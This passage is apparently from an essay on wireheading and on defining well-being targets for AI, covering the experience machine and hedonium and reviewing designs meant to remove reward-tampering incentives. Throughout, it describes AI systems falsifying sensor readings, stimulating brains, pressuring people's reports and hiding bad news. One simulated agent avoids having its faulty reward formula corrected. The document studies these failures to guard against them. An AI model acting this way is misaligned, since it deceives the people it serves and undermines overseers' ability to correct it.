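Nozick's machine is also a poor test of wireheading in that it gives people false beliefs about where they are and what they are doing. An electric current could make them feel wonderful while they still saw the world as it is. When Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, replaced the machine with the closer case of an experience pill, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. A good deal of the resistance to the machine may therefore come from not wanting to live in an illusion.

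Other wording shifts the answers the opposite way. In 2021, Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a world where every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high and no other experiences. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should desire. Respondents may have imagined boredom, which the machine would prevent, or felt disgust at anything like heroin. The question was also about the world's future, so they may have answered it on moral grounds instead of considering what would be good for each individual.

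### Wanting more than pleasure

In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not take a pill that gave him the joy of scientific discovery without the discovery. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, tries to support this kind of intuition with neuroscience. He asks people whether they would accept "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for a very long life, if scientists then launched them into deep space so that nobody could ever interfere. Most refuse. He then argues that because wanting and liking are separate, we can want things for reasons other than the pleasure they bring. He concludes that we can't make a powerful AI safe just by programming it to maximise pleasure.

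Neuroscience provides evidence against one hedonist reply. Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. People who lose touch with reality usually suffer for it, so we might have learned to dislike illusion even in an imaginary case where it does no harm. But Muehlhauser describes rats that had only ever disliked very salty water. The first time they ran short of salt, their brain activity showed signs that they wanted the salty water, before they had ever found it pleasant. This suggests that at least some desires do not depend on earlier pleasure.

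A weaker version of Silverstein's reply is still defensible. The thought of leaving one's family to enter a machine is distressing, and people may be avoiding that distress even when told to ignore it. Many of us put off going to the dentist for the same reason.

The neuroscience is weaker evidence that anything besides pleasure is good for us. A smoker may crave a cigarette he no longer enjoys, and we don't conclude that smoking it would benefit him. If wanting can occur without liking, a hedonist could say that our wants, including our wish to stay out of the machine, are a poor guide to what is good for us.

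The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart discussed a similar case before Nozick, imagining people who could stimulate their own brains as Olds and Milner's rats did. He suggested that we might call such a person contented but hesitate to call him happy, because calling someone happy partly expresses our approval of how he lives. If Smart is right, some of the dispute is about our attitude to this person rather than how his life feels to him. Our disapproval may or may not be a mistake.

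### Changing what someone wants

A machine could also stimulate wanting, as one reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out, so that people wanted nothing except what it gave them. The philosopher Richard Arneson illustrates the problem with an imaginary pill. Suppose he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires and make him want only casual sex, religious sermons, mindless work and television, but it would also leave him more satisfied over the rest of his life. He would not be deceived about what he was doing, so the objection to Nozick's machine does not apply.

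We can argue that the pill would still harm him:

1. What is good for someone depends on what they care about, now or in a future that will come about anyway.
2. Arneson cares about Sam, his friends and his work, and does not want to lose them.
3. He will care about sermons and television only if he takes the pill, so those future desires give him no reason to take it.
4. So the pill would make him worse off.

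On this view, we have reason to satisfy people's preferences but no reason to create preferences just to satisfy them. By similar reasoning, the AI that Tomasik imagined might refuse to rewrite itself for maximum reward.

People can still be wrong about what is good for them. A young man who saves nothing for retirement is ignoring desires he will have at 70 regardless of what he does now. A harder case is a severely depressed man who refuses treatment because he wants nothing. If treatment would give him new interests, the third premise seems to imply that those interests don't count in favour of treating him. A defender could reply that he already wants his misery to end, but then the argument depends on finding a suitable desire that he has now.

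A hedonist would say the pill is good for Arneson if it gives him more pleasure. They can still object to forcing it on him, because overriding people's wishes often does harm and destroys trust. But they have to say he would be making a mistake if he refused it to stay with Sam.

### Happiness that still responds to the world

Some supporters of engineered happiness want to keep much of ordinary life. The philosopher David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to give people what he calls information-sensitive gradients of well-being. Everyone would feel good all the time, but they would feel better when things went well than when they went badly. Suppose a friend's illness would normally lower someone's mood from +1 to −8. If their mood were always 10 points higher, the illness would lower it from +11 to +2. The drop is the same size, so it could still prompt them to visit the friend.

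In Rutledge's equation for momentary happiness, this would mean raising the baseline w₀ without changing the effects of events. Nobody knows how to do that. It would count as wireheading on a broad definition because it would act directly on the brain, but it would avoid most of what people dislike about electrodes. Critics could still object that someone who feels +2 about a friend's illness does not really understand what has happened.

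Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, worries more about tolerance and fixation. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something great, slow euphoria from opioids or a hug, and spiritual euphoria from how we picture life as a whole. Drugs that produce the fast or slow kind weaken with each use and leave people feeling the opposite when they stop. Relying on an essay by Pearce, he thinks electrodes avoid both problems. But people and animals with electrodes may neglect everything else. Fast euphoria is especially risky because it reinforces whatever someone is doing at the time, which is why people on methamphetamine can repeat one task for many hours.

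His solution is to redesign the brain so that each euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes a different one easier to feel. Fast euphoria would lead to spiritual euphoria, spiritual to slow, and slow back to fast. His imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, work with great zest in the morning, have creative and mystical experiences in the afternoon, and relax blissfully at night.

As an invented example, suppose the strengths of fast, spiritual and slow euphoria start at 8, 4 and 3. Each hour spent in one lowers its strength by 1 and raises the next by 1, and Leona stays in one until another is stronger. After three hours of fast euphoria the strengths are 5, 7 and 3, so she moves on to spiritual euphoria. Three hours later they are 5, 4 and 6, and she moves on to slow euphoria. The total is always 15, so the strongest of the three never falls below 5. With an ordinary drug, each use lowers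 one number without raising another.

The idea is purely speculative. Gómez-Emilsson studied how people moved among 176 emotions in their online mood updates, but that study only describes how unmodified people behave. He expects the necessary genetic engineering to cost billions of dollars. He also wants wireheads to perceive their surroundings accurately and be useful to others, partly because he fears they would otherwise lose out to competitors who didn't care about feelings.

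Leona does not act compulsively, but her moods follow a cycle more than events. If her friend fell ill one morning, she might still spend the morning in fast euphoria. Under Pearce's proposal, moods respond more to events, so it would probably appeal more to someone who thinks feelings should fit what is happening.

### A judgement can be altered too

Replacing pleasure with life satisfaction does not remove the problem. If well-being consists in judging that one's life is going well, then anything that makes that judgement more favourable increases well-being. Someone who decided that their life was going perfectly would be correct.

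One answer is that people can't simply choose to believe their life is a 10, even if they can say so on a survey. But a system that could alter the brain processes behind that judgement could change the belief without the person having to choose it.

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how hard this is to avoid. He imagines giving someone an injection that brings no pleasure but makes them wake each morning with a strong desire for another one, which they can always have. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, this addiction would make the person's life better. We could instead count only desires about one's life as a whole, which comes very close to measuring life satisfaction. Most people don't want to be addicts, so addiction would no longer improve their lives. But a system that could make someone want a drug might also be able to make them content with being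 an addict.

Life satisfaction theorists who exclude judgements formed in the wrong way can reject this contentment. Their target would then have to include how a person formed a judgement, as well as the judgement itself.

### From happier people to matter arranged for pleasure

So far we have assumed that the people whose pleasure is rising continue to exist. A system that maximised total pleasure might have no reason to keep them alive. Human brains evolved to survive and reproduce, so they are very unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure. The system might produce more by turning whatever matter it could reach into something simpler that felt as much pleasure as possible. Writers on AI call this hypothetical material hedonium or orgasmium.

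Suppose computer simulations can feel. Simulating a marriage requires simulating years of memories, quarrels and other people, whereas the moment when someone accepts a proposal could run on a loop. If a day of simulated ordinary life averages +2 happiness an hour, it contributes 48. If the same computing power could run 2,400 hours of the proposal at +8 an hour, those hours would contribute 19,200.

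Companionship might also take too much computation. If 1,000 simulated people all know one another, each needs a mental model of the other 999, which makes 999,000 models in total. Simulating each person alone on a separate island would require none of these models. Unless friendship adds enough pleasure to justify the extra computation, the system would choose the isolated people, or perhaps something much simpler, such as a butterfly endlessly enjoying the same flower.

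A hedonist about well-being does not have to accept this. Hedonism is only a view about what is good for each individual. To get from there to hedonium, we also have to assume that we should maximise total pleasure, no matter who feels it. Someone who cares about making people happy, but not about creating more happy beings, would object that existing people would lose all their future pleasure.

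Utilitarians who do want to maximise the total could hope that pleasure requires a life much like ours, perhaps because consciousness requires memory and plans. If so, maximising pleasure might mean creating happy lives. But the value of friendship and memory would then depend on an uncertain fact about consciousness. If the loop turned out to be conscious, anyone who still rejected it would value something besides pleasure.

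They could instead accept the loop. The person in it is never bored, because every proposal feels like the first, and each moment feels as good as one we would treasure. We may dislike the idea because we imagine the loop from outside. It is also unclear whether running an identical moment a million times would produce a million pleasures or only one, and a system could not calculate the total without an answer.

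### What each view implies for a target

These views lead to different targets. The table assumes that the stimulation is permanent, pleasant and harmless.

| View of well-being | Is the stimulation good for the person? | What the target would have to track |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | Pleasure and displeasure over the whole of a person's life |
| Desire theory, counting only desires the system did not create | Only if the person wants it or it helps them get what they want | Whether the things they wanted have actually happened |
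| Life satisfaction | Only if they judge their life to be better | The judgement, and how the system influenced it |
| Objective list | Partly | Pleasure, along with goods such as friendship and knowledge |

Only a hedonist could, in principle, use a target computed from brain data alone. Even then, the designer would still have to decide whether the system may raise total happiness by creating new beings or replacing existing ones.

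A designer who is unsure which view is right can use the reasoning behind Rowland's experiment. If a better job and a brain implant would give a resident equal pleasure, the resident loses nothing by choosing the job if hedonism is true and may gain something if it is false. The choice is harder when the implant would give much more pleasure. If the job adds 1 point of pleasure an hour and the implant adds 5, a resident who chooses the job gives up 4 points an hour. None of the surveys measured how much pleasure a real achievement is worth.

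## Can the target be defined so that wireheading does not count?

A careful definition can rule out some kinds of wireheading, but each of the main proposals either allows others or excludes things we want to keep. Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, suggests testing any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He recommends checking whether that life would contain goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. He is also wary of any target on which direct brain stimulation or simulated experience would score highly.

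A definition of the target can only affect whether a system is rewarded for triggering the brain marker without the feeling, producing the feeling directly, or altering or replacing the person. No definition can stop the system from falsifying its readings, because whether it can do so depends on how engineers build it.

### Reward or desire?

People value things in several ways, and Butlin asks which of these an AI should learn from. One candidate is a person's reward function, the innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning. It assigns positive values to food, sex and some kinds of company, and negative values to injury and illness. We learn to value other things, such as ice cream, books or a particular friend.

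A life with as much reward as possible might be better than it sounds. If social rewards require real relationships, it would include friends and family as well as plenty of food and little physical suffering. Some psychologists think progress in learning is rewarding in itself, so a person living it would probably gain knowledge and skills too.

Wireheading is hard to exclude because the brain generates the reward signal itself. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, reward reaches the agent from outside. But a person only sees or tastes something, and the brain computes how rewarding it is. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concludes that the agent in the theory corresponds to something inside the mind, not to the whole person. On that view, an electric current that triggers the signal is as rewarding as dinner with friends. We could count only the reward from real dinners,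 but then we would also have to check that the dinner took place. Butlin adds that people may have several learning systems with different reward functions, in which case there is no single total to maximise.

Heroin shows the difference between reward and desire. Most people who have never tried it don't want to, although their reward systems would respond to it strongly. They refuse because of what they know about addiction and what they care about, and a recording of the reward system's response would include neither. Real heroin would probably also score badly on reward over a lifetime, because withdrawal, illness and poverty are unrewarding, but many people would refuse even a harmless version.

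*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward in AI training mainly shapes the system and usually does not measure how good outcomes are. If human reward works the same way, the total would be a poor measure of how well a person's life has gone, just as a count of her teachers' praise would be for a musician.

If the target were fulfilled desires, stimulation that people don't want would not count. But a system could create a desire and then satisfy it, as in Parfit's example of addictive injections. To exclude such desires, someone would have to find out where each desire came from.

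### Requiring several measures to agree

If one measure is easy to fool, we could use several and count only the lowest:

score = the smallest of (brain marker, self-report, behaviour, health)

Suppose a resident scores 5 out of 10 on all four measures. A drug that directly raises only the marker might change the scores to 10, 5, 5 and 4. The average would rise from 5 to 6, but the lowest score would fall to 4, so a system judged on the lowest score would gain nothing from using the drug.

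A powerful optimiser could still find actions that fool all four measures. If an action has a 10% chance of fooling each measure, and the chances are independent, about one action in 10,000 will fool them all. A system that considers 100,000 actions will find about ten. The chances are probably not independent, because the same brain produces the marker, the report and the behaviour. In the Center for AI Safety's experiments on language models, images optimised for one measure of well-being raised others too.

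Real pleasure is a harder case. If a euphoric drug doesn't harm health, people who take it will score high on the marker, truthfully report that they feel wonderful, and smile a lot. The measures agree because they all measure the feeling accurately. Anyone who thinks the drug is a failure wants to measure something other than how people feel.

People can also be pressured to change what they report. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that a system whose reward depends on a human has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how tampering with human feedback can corrupt a reward function trained on it. If residents learned that low scores led to unwelcome visits, they would soon report high scores and act cheerful in public.

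Requiring agreement can also hide real improvements. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, note that research on how behavioural measures relate to self-reports is limited and inconclusive, and that well-being changes slowly while AI systems optimise quickly. Suppose a lonely man moves closer to his sister. He may feel better within weeks, but his health may take years to improve, and the smallest score might not rise until then. The system would favour whatever raised all four scores quickly, and a drug is more likely to do that than moving closer to family.

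Using more measures of well-being might help. One plan, which *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises, relies on the many signals an AI could collect from the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests adding a second system that looks for situations the first expects to be highly rewarding but a person would rate poorly. This might well catch the euphoric drug, but only because a person judged that the result was not what they wanted.

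### Happiness that depends on the facts

The philosopher Wayne Sumner identifies well-being with authentic happiness. On his view, people do well when they are satisfied with their lives and that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) explains that satisfaction is informed if no further facts would change how people evaluate their lives, and autonomous if their evaluation does not come from indoctrination, coercion or exploitation.

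Sumner's view is partly a response to the case of a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife has been unfaithful, his children were nice to him only to borrow the car, and his partner has been stealing from the firm. A hedonist has to say that his life went very well for him. Sumner can say that it may not have, because the businessman might have judged it differently if he had known. On Sumner's view, if he had found out, it would have been up to him whether to call those years happy.

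This would exclude happiness that a system produced by lying to people or by training them to expect very little. But someone could understand exactly what a brain implant does, choose it freely and remain glad of it. Their happiness seems to meet both conditions. Sumner could accept this result, though his theory would then rule out wireheading only when people are deceived or manipulated. Badhwar objects in *Happiness* that Sumner's conditions let even clearly inauthentic people count as authentic.

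Petersen gives a different counterexample. A man points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. You have never felt worse, but the gun was a toy. If feelings that depend on false beliefs don't count, those ten seconds were not bad for you. A system that followed this rule could frighten people with false alarms whenever that was useful, without lowering its score. Sumner's defenders could apply the condition only to happiness and count all misery, but they would need to explain why false beliefs cancel happiness but not misery.

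Fred Feldman's version keeps pleasure as the basis of well-being but discounts pleasure taken in things that are not real. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, states the rule like this:

contribution to well-being = I, if what the person enjoys is real
contribution to well-being = n × I, if it is not

I is the intensity of the pleasure, and n is a positive number well below 1. Suppose n is 0.1 and a father takes 8 points of pleasure in his daughter's success at university. If she is succeeding, the pleasure counts for all 8 points. If she dropped out a year ago and has been inventing her marks, it counts for 0.8.

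Berkovski tests the rule with a dessert that looks and tastes like cheesecake but is really chicken. Someone who enjoys it as cheesecake is mistaken, so we should discount the pleasure. But someone who just enjoys the taste is not mistaken, because they really are having that taste. The same is true of a person who enjoys the feeling an electrode produces. The rule would therefore discount the pleasure of a simulated marriage but fully count the pleasure of electrical stimulation enjoyed only as a feeling.

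We could discount wireheading by also considering how valuable the enjoyed thing is. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo 2020) describes a theory in which the same enjoyment does a person more good if its object is more valuable. Pleasure in an electric current might then count for very little. But someone would have to decide how much a sensation is worth compared with a friendship.

A brain scan cannot apply any of these rules alone, because two people can be in the same brain state when only one of them is right about the world. Oesterheld (2018), in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, gives formulas that make the problem precise:

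well-being as fulfilled preferences = Σ P(u | a) × u(h)
well-being as believed fulfilment = Σ P(u | a) × E[u(h) | a]

Here a is the person's physical state, u is one possible description of what they want, P(u | a) is the probability that u is the right description given a, and h is the true history of the world. The first formula uses the actual value of that history to the person, and the second uses the value we would expect from the information stored in their brain.

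Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main aim in life is to protect the environment. Suppose we know that all she wants is for a certain wetland to survive, and that its survival is worth 1 to her and its loss 0. Everything she has seen and read suggests a 90% chance that it will survive. Last night a developer drained it, and nobody has told her. Her well-being is 0 by the first formula and 0.9 by the second. A system that maximised the second number would try to keep the news from her.

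Anna's brain is the same this morning whether or not the wetland is still there, so somebody has to check the wetland to apply the first formula or Feldman's rule. Berkovski argues that this undermines the rule as a form of hedonism, since well-being would then depend on the wetland as well as on Anna's pleasure. That objection matters less to a designer who only wants a good target, but the target would need far more than brain data. Sumner's theory would be even harder to apply, because to learn whether the businessman would change his mind, we would have to tell him the truth or predict how he would react to it.

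### Feelings from ordinary causes

We could ask how a feeling came about instead of whether it fits the facts. A simple rule would count a feeling only if it resulted from what the person perceived, thought or did, without a drug or device acting directly on the brain. This excludes feelings produced by Heath's electrodes or injected heroin. The rule also needs no theory of the good life, which makes it attractive to engineers.

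Antidepressants are a problem for the rule. Suppose a woman takes one and after two months enjoys seeing her friends again. Her pleasure comes partly from her friends and partly from a drug that changed how her brain responds to them. If we exclude that pleasure from the target, the system has no reason to offer her a treatment that works.

Wireheading could still count if we relaxed the rule to include any feeling with an ordinary trigger, even when a drug has made the person more responsive. The hotspot drugs worked this way in rats, making them like sugar more. A system could give everyone a similar drug and serve them sugar water, and the relaxed rule would count all their pleasure.

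Meditation passes the strict rule because it involves only thought and attention. Yet a skilled meditator might feel calm and happy for hours in a bare room, with feelings as disconnected from circumstances as those of someone with an implant. If we object to wireheading because it breaks that connection, the rule permits something just as bad. But if meditation seems fine, the connection may matter less than we thought, or it may matter that the meditator worked for the feeling and can stop.

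If we ignore an anaesthetic's effect and count the pain the patient would have felt without it, the system has no reason to use anaesthetic during surgery. If we count only what the patient feels, anaesthetic is an improvement, but so is sedating anyone who is unhappy. Someone who averages −1 an hour through 16 waking hours a day would total −480 over a 30-day month, but 0 if kept unconscious throughout.

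A rule allowing only drugs that treat illness or restore normal functioning would permit antidepressants and anaesthetic during surgery, and forbid a month of sedation for ordinary unhappiness. But somebody would have to decide what normal functioning is. A person who has always been a little gloomy might be ill or might just have a low baseline, and brain data alone would not be enough to tell which.

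The rule also allows anything that works through the senses. A slot machine produces thrills through ordinary perception and action, and so would a convincing simulation shown on a headset. Butlin's warning about simulated experience applies here. A system that could not act directly on people's brains might instead become extremely good at making games.

### Changes people endorsed beforehand

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), a person rewards an AI for its help, and the AI operates on the person's brain so that the rewards keep coming whether it helps or not. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes judging every possible future by the values people have now:

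value of a future = u(history up to now, that future)

The system learns a person's values from the history up to now. It then simulates that person exploring a predicted future and rating it from 0 to 1. Suppose the system could alter a man's brain so that he loved staring at a blank wall. His altered self would rate this future 1, but his present self might rate it 0.1. If his present self would rate a future with his family and job 0.8, the system should not alter his brain. Changing his values would not improve the score, because the system uses the values it has already learned.

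This definition comes closest to excluding unwanted changes to people. It also leaves room for someone who really wants an implant, which many people would count as an advantage. But it works badly for children. A four-year-old might reject a future with school, vaccinations and fewer sweets, and an infant has no settled values to consult. Parents can decide for them, as they do now, but that replaces the child's judgement with the parents'.

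Sumner's theory has a gap here too. Petersen explains that its conditions apply only to people capable of meeting them, so for small children and animals the capacity for enjoyment and suffering is enough. Pleasure that an electrode gave a baby would therefore count, even though the false happiness it gave an adult might not.

Severe depression is again a hard case, because a man who wants nothing would rate every possible future close to 0, even recovery. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, argues that Sumner's autonomy condition cannot correct poor evaluative attitudes, because it concerns the social origins of people's values. That seems right here, since the man may be depressed without anyone having indoctrinated or exploited him. We could consult the values he had before he became ill, but if his depression began when he was 13, those values may be a poor guide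 to how he should live as an adult.

Values also change without any illness. Suppose a man now prefers pushpin, a simple children's game, but will want poetry for the rest of his life. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) argues that giving him pushpin permanently would not make him better off than giving him poetry. If so, the values someone has today should not always decide what is good for them later. Some philosophers hope to avoid this problem by appealing to the desires we would have if fully informed. Heathwood replies that a fully informed person could still change their mind about what they want for its own sake.

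A system could instead update people's values every year and ask for approval again. But small changes can add up to one that nobody would have accepted at the start. A woman who cares about poetry at 10 out of 10 might agree each January to care one point less in exchange for a little more pleasure. After ten years she wouldn't care about poetry at all, although she had approved every step.

An AI can change a person's preferences without any plan to manipulate her. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even an AI whose rewards match a person's true utility will change her preferences through its recommendations, and may leave her with less control over later choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists preference change among the recognised difficulties of aligning AI with people's preferences. Keeping a person's values fixed prevents this drift,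 but it also prevents the changes in values that come with growing up.

### Aiming at flourishing

The broadest proposal is to aim for several goods rather than one quantity. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for AI systems that remain safe while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. For them, flourishing includes physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and they expect the balance to differ between people and cultures. They do not choose between theories of well-being, because they think pleasure, fulfilled desires, virtue and other goods support one another.

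They also want users and communities to choose the goals. They compare the AI to a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client and gives advice but lets the client decide. A user might authorise an AI to help them act on their long-term aims, for example by discouraging them from gambling. If a company chose those aims for them, Laukkonen and colleagues would call it technocratic imposition.

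Stimulating pleasure with an electrode raises the score less when the target is broad, since pleasure is only one part of it. How much less depends on how we combine the parts. Suppose a man scores 5 out of 10 on each of health, satisfaction, meaning, character and relationships. With an implant that fills him with joy, his scores become 6, 10, 10, 3 and 2. He has lost most of his friends, but his average has risen from 5 to 6.2. If we set a minimum of, say, 4 for each part, the implant would fail. But someone would have to choose the minimum, and a system could still search for ways to reach it without giving him real friends.

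Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that they reject treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. The reply is good, but it relies on changing how the system pursues its goals. They also want to build definitions of flourishing into tests for AI models, and any such test can become a new proxy. Benchmarks for good outcomes are only beginning to appear, so nobody yet knows how well a strong optimiser could score on them without helping anyone.

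Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions, but a user could presumably ask such a system for as much pleasure as possible. Refusing would be paternalistic, while agreeing would mean that the definition of flourishing had not prevented wireheading. Many of us would accept wireheading for an adult who understood the choice, but the system would then need a way to tell whether a user understands it.

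### What each definition leaves open

The table assumes that someone can measure everything each definition requires.

| What the target counts | Falsify the reading | Drive the marker without the feeling | Produce the feeling directly | Alter or replace the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the brain | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Fulfilled desires | Open | Closed | Closed, unless the person wants it | Open |
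| Several measures in agreement | Harder | Harder | Open if it does no visible harm | Open |
| Authentic happiness | Open | Closed | Open for informed volunteers | Closed for manipulation, open for replacement |
| Truth-adjusted pleasure | Open | Closed | Open for pleasure in the sensation itself | Open |
| Feelings from ordinary causes | Open | Closed for drugs and electrodes | Closed for drugs and electrodes, open for simulations | Open for persuasion and replacement |
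| Changes endorsed beforehand | Open | Closed, unless endorsed | Closed, unless endorsed | Open for gradual change and for new people |
| Flourishing | Open | Harder | Depends on how the parts combine | Depends on who chooses the goals |

Designers could combine several of these, for example by counting only happiness that is informed and that the person endorsed beforehand. This would rule out more forms of wireheading, but it would also require more judgements that can't be made from brain measurements. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pleasure and the Good Life* similarly objects that Feldman's theory adjusts the value of pleasure by outside standards until little of hedonism's original idea remains.

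For example, if n in Feldman's rule is 0.1, then 8 points of pleasure taken in an imaginary friend are worth 0.8 points taken in a real one. If n is 0.5, they are worth 4. A very good decoder might measure the 8, but no recording of the brain could show which value of n is correct. We could ask people what n should be, but a system that benefited from a higher n would then have an incentive to influence their answers.

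## Can the system be built so that it has no reason to wirehead?

Designers can also leave the measure as it is and change how a system uses it. Several such designs remove the system's reason to falsify its readings, and some have worked in small simulations. Removing the system's reason to stimulate people's brains is harder, because stimulation really changes what the instrument measures. To prevent such stimulation, most of the designs need someone to decide in advance which changes count as improving a life.

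### Treating the reading as evidence

Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning, in which an AI system treats its reward as evidence about what is valuable. A doctor similarly uses a thermometer to find out how a patient is, and wouldn't try to cure a fever by cooling the thermometer.

This change is not enough by itself, because a system can forge evidence. Suppose the system in charge of the city's headsets assigns a 2/3 probability that a resident who lives alone is lonely, in which case leaving her alone is worth 3, and a 1/3 probability that she loves solitude, in which case it is worth 9. Introducing her to her neighbours is worth 7 either way. Leaving her alone has an expected value of (2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × 9) = 5, so the introduction is better. But the system could leave her alone and alter her headset to report 9. It would then infer that she loves solitude and value the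 result at 9. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further rule, such a system values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

Their rule compares two estimates. B(r | s) is the probability that the system will observe a reading of r in situation s. C(r | s) is the probability that the situation is really worth r, given what the system believes about value. The system may take an action only if, in every situation that might result and for every r,

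B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Altering the headset makes a reading of 9 certain, so B is 1, but C is only 1/3. Because the two estimates differ, the rule forbids altering the headset. The rule allows the system to leave both the resident and her headset alone, because the estimates then agree. Designers don't have to list the ways of tampering or recognise them in advance.

Among the permitted actions, the value of an action a simplifies to

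value of a = Σ P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s)

where u is a possible account of what is valuable and P(u) is its probability before the reading arrives. The reading has dropped out of the formula, so the system gains nothing by choosing an action for the reading it will produce. It can still learn from readings afterwards. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your mind about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

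They tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, five situations combined with four sensor conditions. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or at +3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. Under most settings, the system constrained by the rule could choose only states with an honest sensor. This confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence about realistic systems, since each agent made a single choice and knew exactly where it would lead. The proof also assumes that the two estimates agree whenever the sensor is honest, and it doesn't rule out accidental tampering.

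The rule might even stop the system from stimulating people's brains. Suppose a current is certain to produce a reading of 10, but the system gives a 50% chance to an account of well-being that values the resulting pleasure at only 4. B is then 1 and C is 0.5, so the rule forbids the current. If the designers had included only accounts that value the pleasure at 10, the rule would allow the current. Designers therefore need to include the correct account among the possibilities, though they don't need to know which one it is. The rule could also forbid a good new antidepressant if the drug's effect on the reading was certain but the value of that effect was in dispute.

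*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* also points out that a system that learns its goal from people can influence what it learns by manipulating them. For example, the system could persuade a person wearing a headset to want less, even if the headset worked perfectly.

### Judging plans by the present objective

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a simpler way to stop a system from rewriting its own formula. The system predicts what each plan would lead to, then scores those outcomes with the formula it has now. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the change like this, for a system making a plan at time k:

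ordinary system: Σ Rₜ(sₜ)
system using its present objective: Σ Rₖ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, Rₜ is the formula used at that time, and Rₖ is the formula used now.

Suppose the city's residents average 4 and better parks would raise them to 6. The system could also replace its formula with one that always gives 10. An ordinary system would score that plan at 10. A system using its present formula would score it at 4, because the residents' brains would not change, so it would build the parks. But if it could raise the residents to 10 by stimulating their brains with an electric current, the present formula would give that plan 10 too. The design removes the reason to change the formula but not the reason to stimulate people. It would prevent stimulation only if the present formula already contained a correct account of well-being.

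It doesn't stop the system from feeding the formula false data either. To prevent this, the paper adopts Hibbard's suggestion to calculate the reward from the system's own beliefs about the world. A system that had altered the headset data would know that the residents were no happier, so altering the data would not increase its reward. This requires designers to find and interpret the system's beliefs about happiness, assuming it has any.

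A system that judges everything by its present formula may also resist having that formula corrected, as Tomasik feared. The paper gives the example of a simulated agent that should collect diamonds but has a faulty formula that rewards rocks. The user corrects the formula if the agent passes by. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. The remedy is to make the agent plan as though it would keep its present formula forever. It then has no reason to avoid or cause the correction, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds.

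The argument assumes that the formula affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the world, not on later versions of the formula. The paper derives these results using causal diagrams and leaves testing them to future work.

### Ignoring effects that take the wrong route

A system could also get credit only for effects that reach its target by an approved route. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by marking some part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what we want from it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The system predicts how the delicate part would develop if it took some default action, and scores every other action as though that had happened:

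score of a = reward from a, with the delicate part as it would be under the default action

In their first simulation, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent scores the short path as though the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. The design removes a motive for harm but doesn't give the agent any concern for the person. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short path.

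The second simulation was a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Marking users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that it is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it, and they don't know how to prove that something is stable.

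With a brain-based target, designers can't mark the whole brain as delicate, because everything a person enjoys affects the brain, and the system would get no credit even for a good concert. They would have to separate the routes by which the system can affect the brain. Suppose a concert raises the average reading by 1 through what people hear, and a drug in the drinks would raise it by another 4. If the designers exclude the drug's route, the system gets credit for only the 1 and has no reason to add the drug. But someone still has to decide which routes to exclude, and antidepressants and convincing simulations are as hard to classify here as they were when we tried to count only feelings from ordinary causes.

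The calculation is also difficult, because once effects extend over several steps, designers generally cannot tell from experiments alone how much of an effect came through each route. They would need a simulation of how people's brains would have developed under the default action, and no such simulation exists.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Ordinary training gives a system feedback on the action it has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback can raise its own rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the feedback from the action taken. At each step the system picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It takes the first and asks a supervisor how good the second would be. The supervisor's answer changes how likely the system is to choose the second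 action in future.

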